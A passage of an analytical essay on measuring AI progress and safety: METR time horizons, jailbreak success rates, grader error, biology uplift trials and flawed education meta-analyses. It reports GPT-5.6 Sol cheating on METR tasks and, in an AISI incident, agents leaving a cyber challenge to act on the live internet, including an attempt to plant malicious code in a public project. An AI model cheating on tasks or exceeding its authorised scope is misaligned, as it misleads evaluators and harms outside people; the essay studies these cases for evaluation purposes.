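|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The first figure assumes that Sol could not have done the tasks honestly, and the last assumes that it could have, but cheating doesn't show either. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the fastest pace in METR's January table.

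The standard rule is the best of the three for someone who wants to know what work Sol will deliver as asked. It's a weak basis for ruling out dangerous capabilities, since a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it without cheating. METR instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is sensible for a safety assessment, but because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result, the result isn't independent confirmation of the trend.

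The measured time horizon also depends on how much cheating METR catches, because any cheating it misses counts as a success. METR looks for suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them.

### Half the time or four times in five

The choice of success rate affects the time horizon more than most of the modelling choices do. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon. Both numbers describe the same curve, so Opus 4.6's result could be reported as "AI can do a day and a half of work" or as "AI is reliable for about an hour".

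At either rate, a user can't count on retrying until the model succeeds. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying helps.

METR found that fitting alternative curves mostly lowers recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, but raises 80% horizons by up to 100%. Noise in the task lengths also affects the two horizons in opposite directions. The true gap between them is therefore probably smaller than the published one.

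An employer might want to know a model's 99% horizon. On GPT-5's curve, this would be about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends on its suite are very similar.

### Where the trend line starts

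METR's January table gives three doubling times for the same measure, depending on which models the trend line includes. The last column shows how long it would take, at each rate, to go from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 32 months |
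| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 14 months |

The first line uses estimates from the old suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The old suite also gives a much shorter doubling time for models since 2024 (109 days) than for the whole period (196 days), so the new tasks did not create the apparent acceleration, though they did strengthen it. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and reflect a slightly different trend.

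The since-2024 figure deserves the most caution because it covers the shortest period and the table gives no interval for it. It also includes only the years in which progress looked fastest, and choosing a starting point after seeing the data can exaggerate a change of pace.

The time scale itself may make progress look faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes, so its successors made their first gains in the range where lengthening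 the horizon takes less improvement.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours roughly a year later, so the horizon doubled about every 100 days. The table's lowest value for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, would still give a doubling time of about 150 days. This comparison is rough because it uses only two models, but it suggests that the flat part of the scale can't explain all of the recent pace.

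METR also compared different shapes for the trend. For models released up to March 2025, exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fitted much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. That test needs repeating with newer models, since the doubling time of 89 days since 2024 is hard to reconcile with a constant doubling time for the whole period.

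News reports can blur these distinctions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was about seven months. A reader who sees both figures could take the difference as evidence that progress has sped up, when the four-month figure is a mistake about the same chart.

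### Horizons on real research work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do outside tests. He uses internal data that Google and OpenAI released in 2026 to estimate that AI reaches 80% success on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Extrapolations from METR's chart that use the Epoch index would predict tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the extrapolated ones.

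METR had already conceded much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, while real work depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR doesn't claim that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can be trusted with 12 hours of work in any job, and Naam's comparison is strong evidence against that claim.

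His argument about growth is more serious, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting METR's curve through each pair of points, with the middle of each range taken as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives:

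| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, within the range of METR's estimates, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the measured range. Still, the calculation shows how Naam and METR could both be right about the pace. Agents may be succeeding on many more long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. In that case, the success rate an analyst chooses affects how fast the horizon grows as well as how long it is.

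Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Even a 50% time horizon computed from OpenAI's own work would therefore depend on the mix of tasks in a given month.

### The conclusions that hold

ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's trend, allowing for uncertain human times and failed attempts and making several other changes. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

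The trend is steadier for a simple reason. If every human time is too long by a factor k, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

log₂(k·h) = log₂ k + log₂ h

The line shifts up by log₂ k, but its slope stays the same. An error that affects short and long tasks by the same proportion therefore doesn't change the doubling time. This includes any error from METR's use of people who are new to a project, if familiarity would save the same proportion of time on every task.

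An error that grows with task length does change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, and typical professionals would have taken twice as long on them, an apparent increase of seven doublings would really be eight. Progress would then be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. If the times for long tasks were overestimated instead, progress would be slower than the chart shows.

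Within those limits, there is strong evidence that AI systems can now do much longer software tasks of the kind METR tests, and that the length of task they can do has grown roughly exponentially over several years. Every doubling time in METR's January table is about seven months or less, and no reanalysis of the human times or curves comes close to eliminating the growth. The evidence for faster growth since 2023 is fairly good, but the 89-day doubling time is too fragile to use as a constant in a forecast. The estimated horizon for any one of the strongest models is even less certain and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

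On 20 November 2026, METR researchers published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update extends the suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

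## Failure rates and uplift in safety evaluations

METR wanted to know how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could do, so its standard rule scored the model's cheating as failing the task. In a safety evaluation, the cheating itself would be the result, and the aggregate would be a failure rate. That rate depends heavily on how evaluators count the chances to fail.

Suppose a company sends a model 100 harmful prompts, ten times each, and gets 20 harmful answers, all to the same 4 prompts. The failure rate is 2% per attempt (20 of 1,000) and 4% per prompt (4 of 100). If the company instead reports the share of models that ever gave a harmful answer, the rate is 100%, because it tested only one model. For AI agents, the usual unit is a run, which is one complete attempt at a long task, and a single run can contain several failures.

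The company can use the rate per attempt to forecast how many harmful answers a given volume of such requests will produce. The rate per prompt is the share of the requests that a persistent user could get answered within ten tries. The company learns little from the rate per model except that the model isn't perfectly safe.

### How attempts add up

If each attempt has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in K attempts is

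1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 18% over 10 attempts and 87% over 100. Reported failure rates of 2% and 87% can therefore describe the same model, and ranking two models is meaningless if one had one attempt per prompt and the other had 100.

An auditor can't simply use the formula to convert one rate into the other, because prompts differ. In each row of this invented example, the model gives a harmful answer on 2% of all attempts:

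| Harmful requests | At least one harmful answer in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 87% |
| Half succeed 4% of the time, half never | 49% |
| 2% always succeed, the rest never | 2% |

To make the conversion, the auditor needs the results for each prompt, which papers often don't publish. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that many papers don't clearly define their attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that someone gets a model to fulfil. One study reported 89% for its own method, using the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival's, using only one response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two percentages therefore don't show that the study's method is better, although it may be.

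Another study gave each of 17 techniques about 50 tries but gave its baseline of unaltered requests only one. For one of the models, the baseline's success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well, it reached 83%, close to the 88% that the study had reported for the best technique. The remaining 5-point difference means little because their grader and model settings differed from the study's, but a technique has to beat 83% to show any benefit beyond that of repeated tries.

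A failure rate can also mislead if it counts answers to harmless requests as failures. The same study reported success rates above 80% for two OpenAI models on a set of ten "harmful" requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with OpenAI's policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless.

If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 independent attempts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would give none in 100 attempts about 5% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluation needs about 3,000 attempts with no harmful answers.

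### Errors by the grader

Someone also has to decide which answers are harmful. With thousands of outputs to check, evaluators often leave this to an AI model. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 3% of safe outputs. The reported rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.9%

This grader is right about 97% of outputs, yet it reports a failure rate nearly four times the true one, and about three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. Safe outputs outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so a 3% error rate on safe outputs produces more false alarms than there are real failures. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 3.4%, and a perfectly safe model would still have a reported rate of 3%.

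False alarms also add up over repeated attempts. If the grader's errors are independent, a perfectly safe model has a 95% chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts at the same prompt. If any flag counts as a failure, the model would be rated unsafe on almost every prompt.

In principle, an auditor can undo the error. If the grader catches a share c of failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe outputs, then

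true rate = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

When the true rate is low, though, the corrected rate is reliable only if f is known very precisely. Checking about 4,500 safe outputs by hand would estimate an f of 3% to within half a point. Even then, the corrected rate could be between 0.4% and 1.6%. Having people review every flagged output usually takes less work. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would read about 39, dismiss 30 and confirm 9, leaving only one of the ten real failures undetected.

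Comparing models with the same grader can still be unfair if the grader's error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This would result if the grader caught 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flagged 16% of its safe outputs, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second. Researchers noticed a similar problem in practice with Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive safe behaviour that their graders often mistook for a harmful answer. This rarely happened with other models. Evaluators should therefore report the grader's error rates separately for each model.

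### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that one set of runs can produce many different rates. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In some runs, agents went beyond the challenge and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. The most serious action was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which the human maintainer rejected.

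AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. AISI also reports the number of runs for each of these two models, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| Unit | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
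| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Models with at least one such run | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Actions taken by Mythos 5 | 17 of 19 | 89% |

The 8% is an average across six models. Mythos 5 did this in a fifth of its runs and the other five never did, so the average would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The 89% is a share of the failures, not a failure rate. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16%, which looks like a failure rate but is nearly double the share of runs affected.

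Even the 21% is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Later agents found and used accounts and other material that this agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and a standard confidence interval would be too narrow.

The test conditions further limit what can be concluded from the figures. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse. It did not tell the agents to stay off real targets. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, though agents also went out of scope in runs without that fault. The agents did not escape AISI's secure test environment, and AISI found no real-world harm from their out-of-scope actions.

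The models aren't sold in this configuration, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The incident is strong evidence that these models can act this way without being asked to, but weak evidence of how often they would in ordinary use. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports the actions, the runs and the conditions together, so readers can at least see that "19" and "10 of 122" describe the same events.

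### One trial and two results

A failure rate describes the model's behaviour. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance on a task when they have access to an AI system, so measuring it requires an experiment with people.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

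The preregistered primary endpoint was completion of a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a model to all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62; the two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence).

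Someone could report the trial as "AI gave novices no advantage" or as "AI made novices 40% more likely to succeed". Both headlines draw on correct summaries, which measure different things. The primary result counts only people who finished the whole sequence, so it is based on nine successes. With two more successes, the AI group would have done better than the other group. The later estimate also uses successes on single tasks, which were much more common. It allows the effect to vary between tasks and some participants to be more skilled than others.

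The primary result supports the claim that few novices could complete the sequence with or without mid-2025 AI, and it shows no sign that AI increased the number who could. Because Hong and colleagues chose this measure beforehand, they could not have picked it for its result. The later estimate tentatively supports the claim that AI helped on individual tasks. Under the statistical model, the probability that it helped is 86%, and an increase of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis because the planned one had so little data, and the estimate's interval includes the possibility of no effect, so the finding needs confirmation in another trial.

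The AI group also had higher completion at 21 of 22 recorded steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who drop out at one step are missing from every later step of the task. A single early lead can therefore produce higher completion at many later steps.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have found "no significant difference" even if AI had doubled the odds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, recommends that developers say what an uplift study does and doesn't have the power to detect.

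The conclusion also depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. Before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25 and a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's interval for the ratio includes 2.25, but its interval for the difference, roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, excludes a gain of 15. The trial therefore counts against the forecast that AI would help many more novices complete the sequence, but it can't rule out that AI doubles a very low completion rate.

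Even a large uplift would not increase risk by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that hypothetical result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which shows that they expected other obstacles to remain. The trial did not test some of these obstacles, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

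### The baseline and the age of the models

Hong and colleagues' baseline was the internet with AI blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. This isolates what AI adds to the rest of the internet, including YouTube, which both groups rated as more helpful than any single AI model. The baseline is less useful for deciding whether to release a new model, because people already have the older models. For that decision, the baseline should be the best AI already available.

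METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used an older model as the baseline, in AI research rather than biology. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a newer model over an older one, so it can't be used as an estimate of the gain from AI over no AI.

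Keeping AI out of a control group is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

Like many published studies of AI, the trial tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, in this case models from mid-2025. In an article for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The article proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the faster benchmark tests are still a good guide. It also suggests that trials may underestimate AI because participants can be slow to learn how to use it. That is plausible, but in this trial, people who used AI more were not detectably more successful on the one task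 where the researchers could test this.

A later reanalysis gives a more specific reason to expect a different result from newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models. For one task, the original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as passing a computer-based planning step. The reanalysis, which used what people did on their last attempt, found only 29 with a workable plan. Twelve people eventually succeeded at the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage is 21% with a denominator of 56 and 41% with a denominator of 29.

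The new denominator attributes some of the failures to the AI's advice instead of the participants' execution. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so the trial is a poor basis for reassurance about current models. The 5.2% and 6.6% are unchanged, and better advice won't necessarily produce more successes, since some participants who followed bad plans might have failed later anyway.

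### Other uplift studies

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect on tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). On any one test, a ratio that high is possible only if the control group gets less than a quarter of the answers right. A tool that raises accuracy from 20% to 83% has a ratio of about 4.16, but it could at most double the accuracy of people who start at 50%.

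This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a test but can't acquire manual skill that way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks, computer analyses and laboratory work. Pooling the 4.16 with the 1.42 would produce an average that describes neither kind of task.

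In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices achieved augmentation but often not synergy. The novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this result reflects those conditions as much as expertise.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial by Amazon's researchers on written plans for misuse, again with non-experts and an internet-only baseline. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and confirmed material uplift in one of the four domains. This result could accurately be reported as either "AI provides uplift" or "AI provides no uplift in most domains".

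Gupta and colleagues separate help with writing a plan from help with revising one. For writing, they compared people who had AI with people who didn't. For revising, they compared plans people wrote without AI on the first day with the same people's revisions, made with AI, on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement includes whatever a second day of work would have brought by itself, which makes the estimate for revising less trustworthy than the one for writing.

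Trials that compare completion times can understate the benefit of AI when they count only people who finish. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. If AI also helped slower people finish, their times would be included in the AI group's average, while similar people in the control group would not finish and would be left out. Half of the RAND participants with AI also encountered refusals, whereas the models in Hong and colleagues' trial ran without safety classifiers. RAND's result is therefore closer to what people get from a product with its safeguards on.

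*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues for measuring success at several points along a task instead of testing for uplift with a single yes-or-no measure. The laboratory trial supports this, since its primary endpoint alone would have missed most of what happened. But researchers still need to name the main measure in advance.

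### Safety scores and general capability

Developers also report safety benchmark scores, but these may partly reflect general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores had a strong positive correlation with both capability and the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. The paper proposes that safety research should pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

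An auditor can make that separation by comparing a model's safety score with those of equally capable models. Suppose models at 140 on a capability index average 60% on a safety benchmark, and models at 150 average 75%. A developer replaces a typical model at 140 with one at 150 that scores 70%. The score has risen by 10 points, but the new model is 5 points below the average for its capability level.

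A high correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't prove that the safety benchmark measures only capability. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if they measured separate things. Some dangers also come from a lack of ability. A model that gives harmful medical advice because it knows little medicine becomes safer as it learns more. Patients benefit whatever the cause, but someone deciding whether to fund safety research needs to know whether the improvement would have happened without it.

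A model that lacks ability can have a low failure rate and so look safe. The five other models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. They may have respected the limits of the challenge, or lacked the skill or persistence to get past them. An evaluator could help distinguish these explanations by asking the same models to carry out similar actions in a closed simulation. If they can't do so when asked, the absence of unsanctioned actions in the original test is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

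## How an audit is done and what audits have found

People found most of the errors described so far by repeating one of the original researchers' steps. A full audit of a meta-analysis repeats every step. The auditor compares the published report with its protocol (the plan written before the work began), reruns the search, rechecks eligibility and extracts numbers again from a sample of papers. The auditor then recomputes the effect sizes, reruns the statistical model, varies the original researchers' choices and reports what changes.

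Few audits reach that step, mainly because the materials are missing. *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses* (Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues, 2025) examined 247 meta-analyses of school programmes published between 2011 and 2023. The last column of the table shows how many supplied the material for each step.

| Step | What the auditor needs | Errors it can catch | Supplied by |
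|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the protocol | A dated public protocol | Rules or outcomes that changed after the results came in | 4% |
| Rerun the search | Full search terms for every database | Eligible studies that the search missed | 9% |
| Recheck eligibility | The inclusion rule, and rejected studies with reasons | Ineligible, duplicate or wrongly rejected studies | 44% |
| Extract a sample again | The original papers and the coding manual | Copying mistakes, the wrong outcome | 17% |
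| Recompute effect sizes | Means, standard deviations and group sizes | Wrong signs, wrong standard deviations | 6% |
| Rerun the model | Effect sizes, standard errors and code | Wrong weights, double counting | 4% |
| Vary the choices | All of the above | Results that hang on one debatable choice | |

The 44% figure is generous because it is for complete flow diagrams, which show how many studies were rejected and why, but not which ones. The 6% figure is for shared datasets and the 4% figure is for shared code.

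An auditor can sometimes work around the gaps. A forest plot usually gives each study's effect and confidence interval, and dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error. An interval from 0.10 to 0.90 gives a standard error of 0.20 and an inverse-variance weight of about 24. With the effects and weights, an auditor can rerun a simple model in an afternoon. The critics of Wang and Fan's retracted paper based their most damaging point on its forest plot.

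An auditor who rechecks eligibility by reading only the included studies will miss any that were wrongly rejected, so the audit can only remove studies from the pool. Reading some of the rejected papers as well avoids this problem.

For the re-extraction, the auditor should copy the numbers without looking at the originals, since it is easy to "find" a figure that one expects. If a share e of all the effect sizes is wrong, a random sample of n will contain at least one error with probability

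1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 10% of the results in a dataset are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including an error. If 2% are wrong, the chance is only 33%. Finding no errors in 20 results is still compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. It makes sense to check the largest and most heavily weighted effects too, but the auditor should report those checks separately, because effects chosen for being suspicious can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset.

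The final report should separate mistakes from disagreements. If the effects on a forest plot average 0.5 but the abstract gives 0.867, one of the numbers is wrong. Including preprints that the auditor would have excluded is a disagreement, and the report should state how much excluding them changes the result.

The same steps work for a benchmark index. Its protocol is the methodology page for the version being audited, rechecking eligibility means looking for broken tasks, and re-extraction means grading a sample of the model's answers again. No audit covers everything, though. A living review of 485 articles on systematic reviews has identified 67 problems that can undermine such reviews, according to GRADE Working Group's *Is Your "Gold Standard" Truly Gold?* (2026).

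### Eight results from three trials

A specification curve varies the choices in combination instead of one at a time. The three-trial example has two baselines, two sets of trials (with and without trial C) and two scales, so there are eight results:

| Baseline | Trials | Mean gain in points | Mean gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | A, B and C | +12 | +0.63 |
| People alone | A and B | +8 | +0.70 |
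| Better of people and AI | A, B and C | −3 | +0.01 |
| Better of people and AI | A and B | +3 | +0.20 |

To draw the curve, an analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each result below it. Results in points and results in standard deviations can't go on the same axis, so this example needs two curves of four results each.

Seven of the eight results are positive, but four of those seven compare the combination of people and AI with people alone. Those four measure whether people do better with the tool, and they would stay positive even if the AI did far better by itself. The other four results address the stricter question. Three of them are positive, but two of those three leave out trial C. If the only reason for leaving it out is its result, those two don't belong on the curve. The remaining two results are a loss of 3 points and a gain of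 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically no difference.

An analyst can also easily inflate the count without any new data. Adding two more ways of standardising the gain over people alone gives four more positive results, which raises the count to 11 out of 12. All the results come from the same three trials, so they don't confirm one another as separate experiments would.

The curve is much more useful for finding out which choices matter. Moving to the stricter baseline lowers the gain by 15 points with trial C and only 5 without it, so the effect of the baseline here depends largely on one trial. Dropping trial C also lowers the gain over people alone from 12 points to 8, but raises it from 0.63 to 0.70 standard deviations. This is because people gained the most points in trial C, but its test also had the widest spread of scores.

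The other checks in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis changed each estimate very little, so a curve of its results would probably form two clusters, one near −0.2 and one near +0.6. The midpoint, about +0.2, would not estimate either effect.

### Fourteen meta-analyses of AI in education

Education researchers have published 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, and all of them report benefits. Patrick O'Neill, an associate professor at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 of them, from 11 journals. The 14 papers have more than 3,000 citations and gain about 200 a month, according to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education*. O'Neill looked at what each meta-analysis claimed to measure and how it combined the results, and he read a sample of the underlying studies.

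It was a forensic audit. *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025) describes such work as checking whether the numbers, images and text in a paper are consistent, though the term "forensic audit" suggests a hunt for fraud.

All 14 meta-analyses failed the audit. NEPC quotes O'Neill's preprint, which concludes that "none had a coherent construct, none sufficiently assessed publication bias" and that all had severe heterogeneity. A construct is what a study sets out to measure. Sawchuk (2026) reports in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* that one meta-analysis pooled a study of physical education in elementary schools with a study of simulations for medical students. Others combined tests of knowledge with measures of motivation, mental health or how much students thought they had learned, and a few included studies that didn't use AI.

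The underlying studies also had problems. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Some papers reported impossible statistics. Others cited research on generative AI from before the technology was publicly available, and O'Neill suspects a chatbot invented some of the references. He said a reader could have caught some of the errors from the abstracts alone.

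Sawchuk also writes that all but two of the meta-analyses failed to control for "dependent variables that might have influenced the findings". This may be a garbled description of a more familiar fault, treating several effects from the same study as independent.

Neither article quotes any of the audited authors, so the coverage gives only one side of the dispute. They could answer the first charge by citing Brini and Leung, who argue that demanding near-identical studies would make meta-analysis impossible, and that a review of remote healthcare can sensibly combine patients with diabetes and patients with lung disease if its question is broad. Wide variation between studies is also not an error, as long as the reviewers report it and try to explain it.

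That defence works for some broad reviews but not very well for these. Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician at Northwestern University who discussed the audit at a webinar in October 2026, compared them to a meta-analysis of whether mathematics education works. The answer depends on how mathematics is taught, and no school has to decide whether to teach it at all. A broad question also doesn't justify counting reduced anxiety as learning, or including a study without AI.

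The audit of 14 meta-analyses gives limited evidence about the other 25. If six of the 39 were sound, a random draw of 14 would still have about a 5% chance of missing all six. If O'Neill picked papers because they were prominent or looked suspicious, more than six could be sound. But all 14 failed, which is enough to show that publication in a reputable journal is a poor guarantee of a sound meta-analysis in this field.

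O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. This gave researchers with disappointing findings less reason to submit them, though it doesn't prove that editors rejected negative results. The finding is consistent with the severe publication bias that *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* inferred from the effect sizes, but unlike that inference, it doesn't depend on a statistical model.

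He has started a meta-analysis of his own. In 44 experiments he considers well designed, the effects ranged from very helpful to very harmful and averaged roughly zero. These calculations are preliminary and need the same checks he applied to the other meta-analyses, beginning with how he decided which experiments were well designed.

A review can also summarise meta-analyses without auditing them. *Meta-Analyses of Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Education*, a conference poster from April 2026, reviews 25 meta-analyses and highlights the effectiveness of AI. Its abstract says the data came from "over 25 unduplicated studies". If that isn't a misprint, the 25 meta-analyses rely repeatedly on a very small body of research, so their agreement means little.

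### Old habits

Ben Williamson's article for NEPC treats weak meta-analyses as a serious problem for research on AI in education. Downes (2026), who has long written about educational technology, doesn't dispute this but objects that the problem isn't new, since education researchers were making the same complaint more than two decades ago.

Pellegrini and colleagues examined 247 meta-analyses in education. The collection ends in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it shows how meta-analyses in education were normally done before chatbots. Only 56% of the reviews had a rule about what the comparison group should be doing, and the rest accepted any comparison group. Of the 217 that dealt with multiple effects from one study, 30% used a model designed for that purpose and 10% treated the effects as independent. Of the 223 that examined heterogeneity, 8% reported a prediction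 interval.

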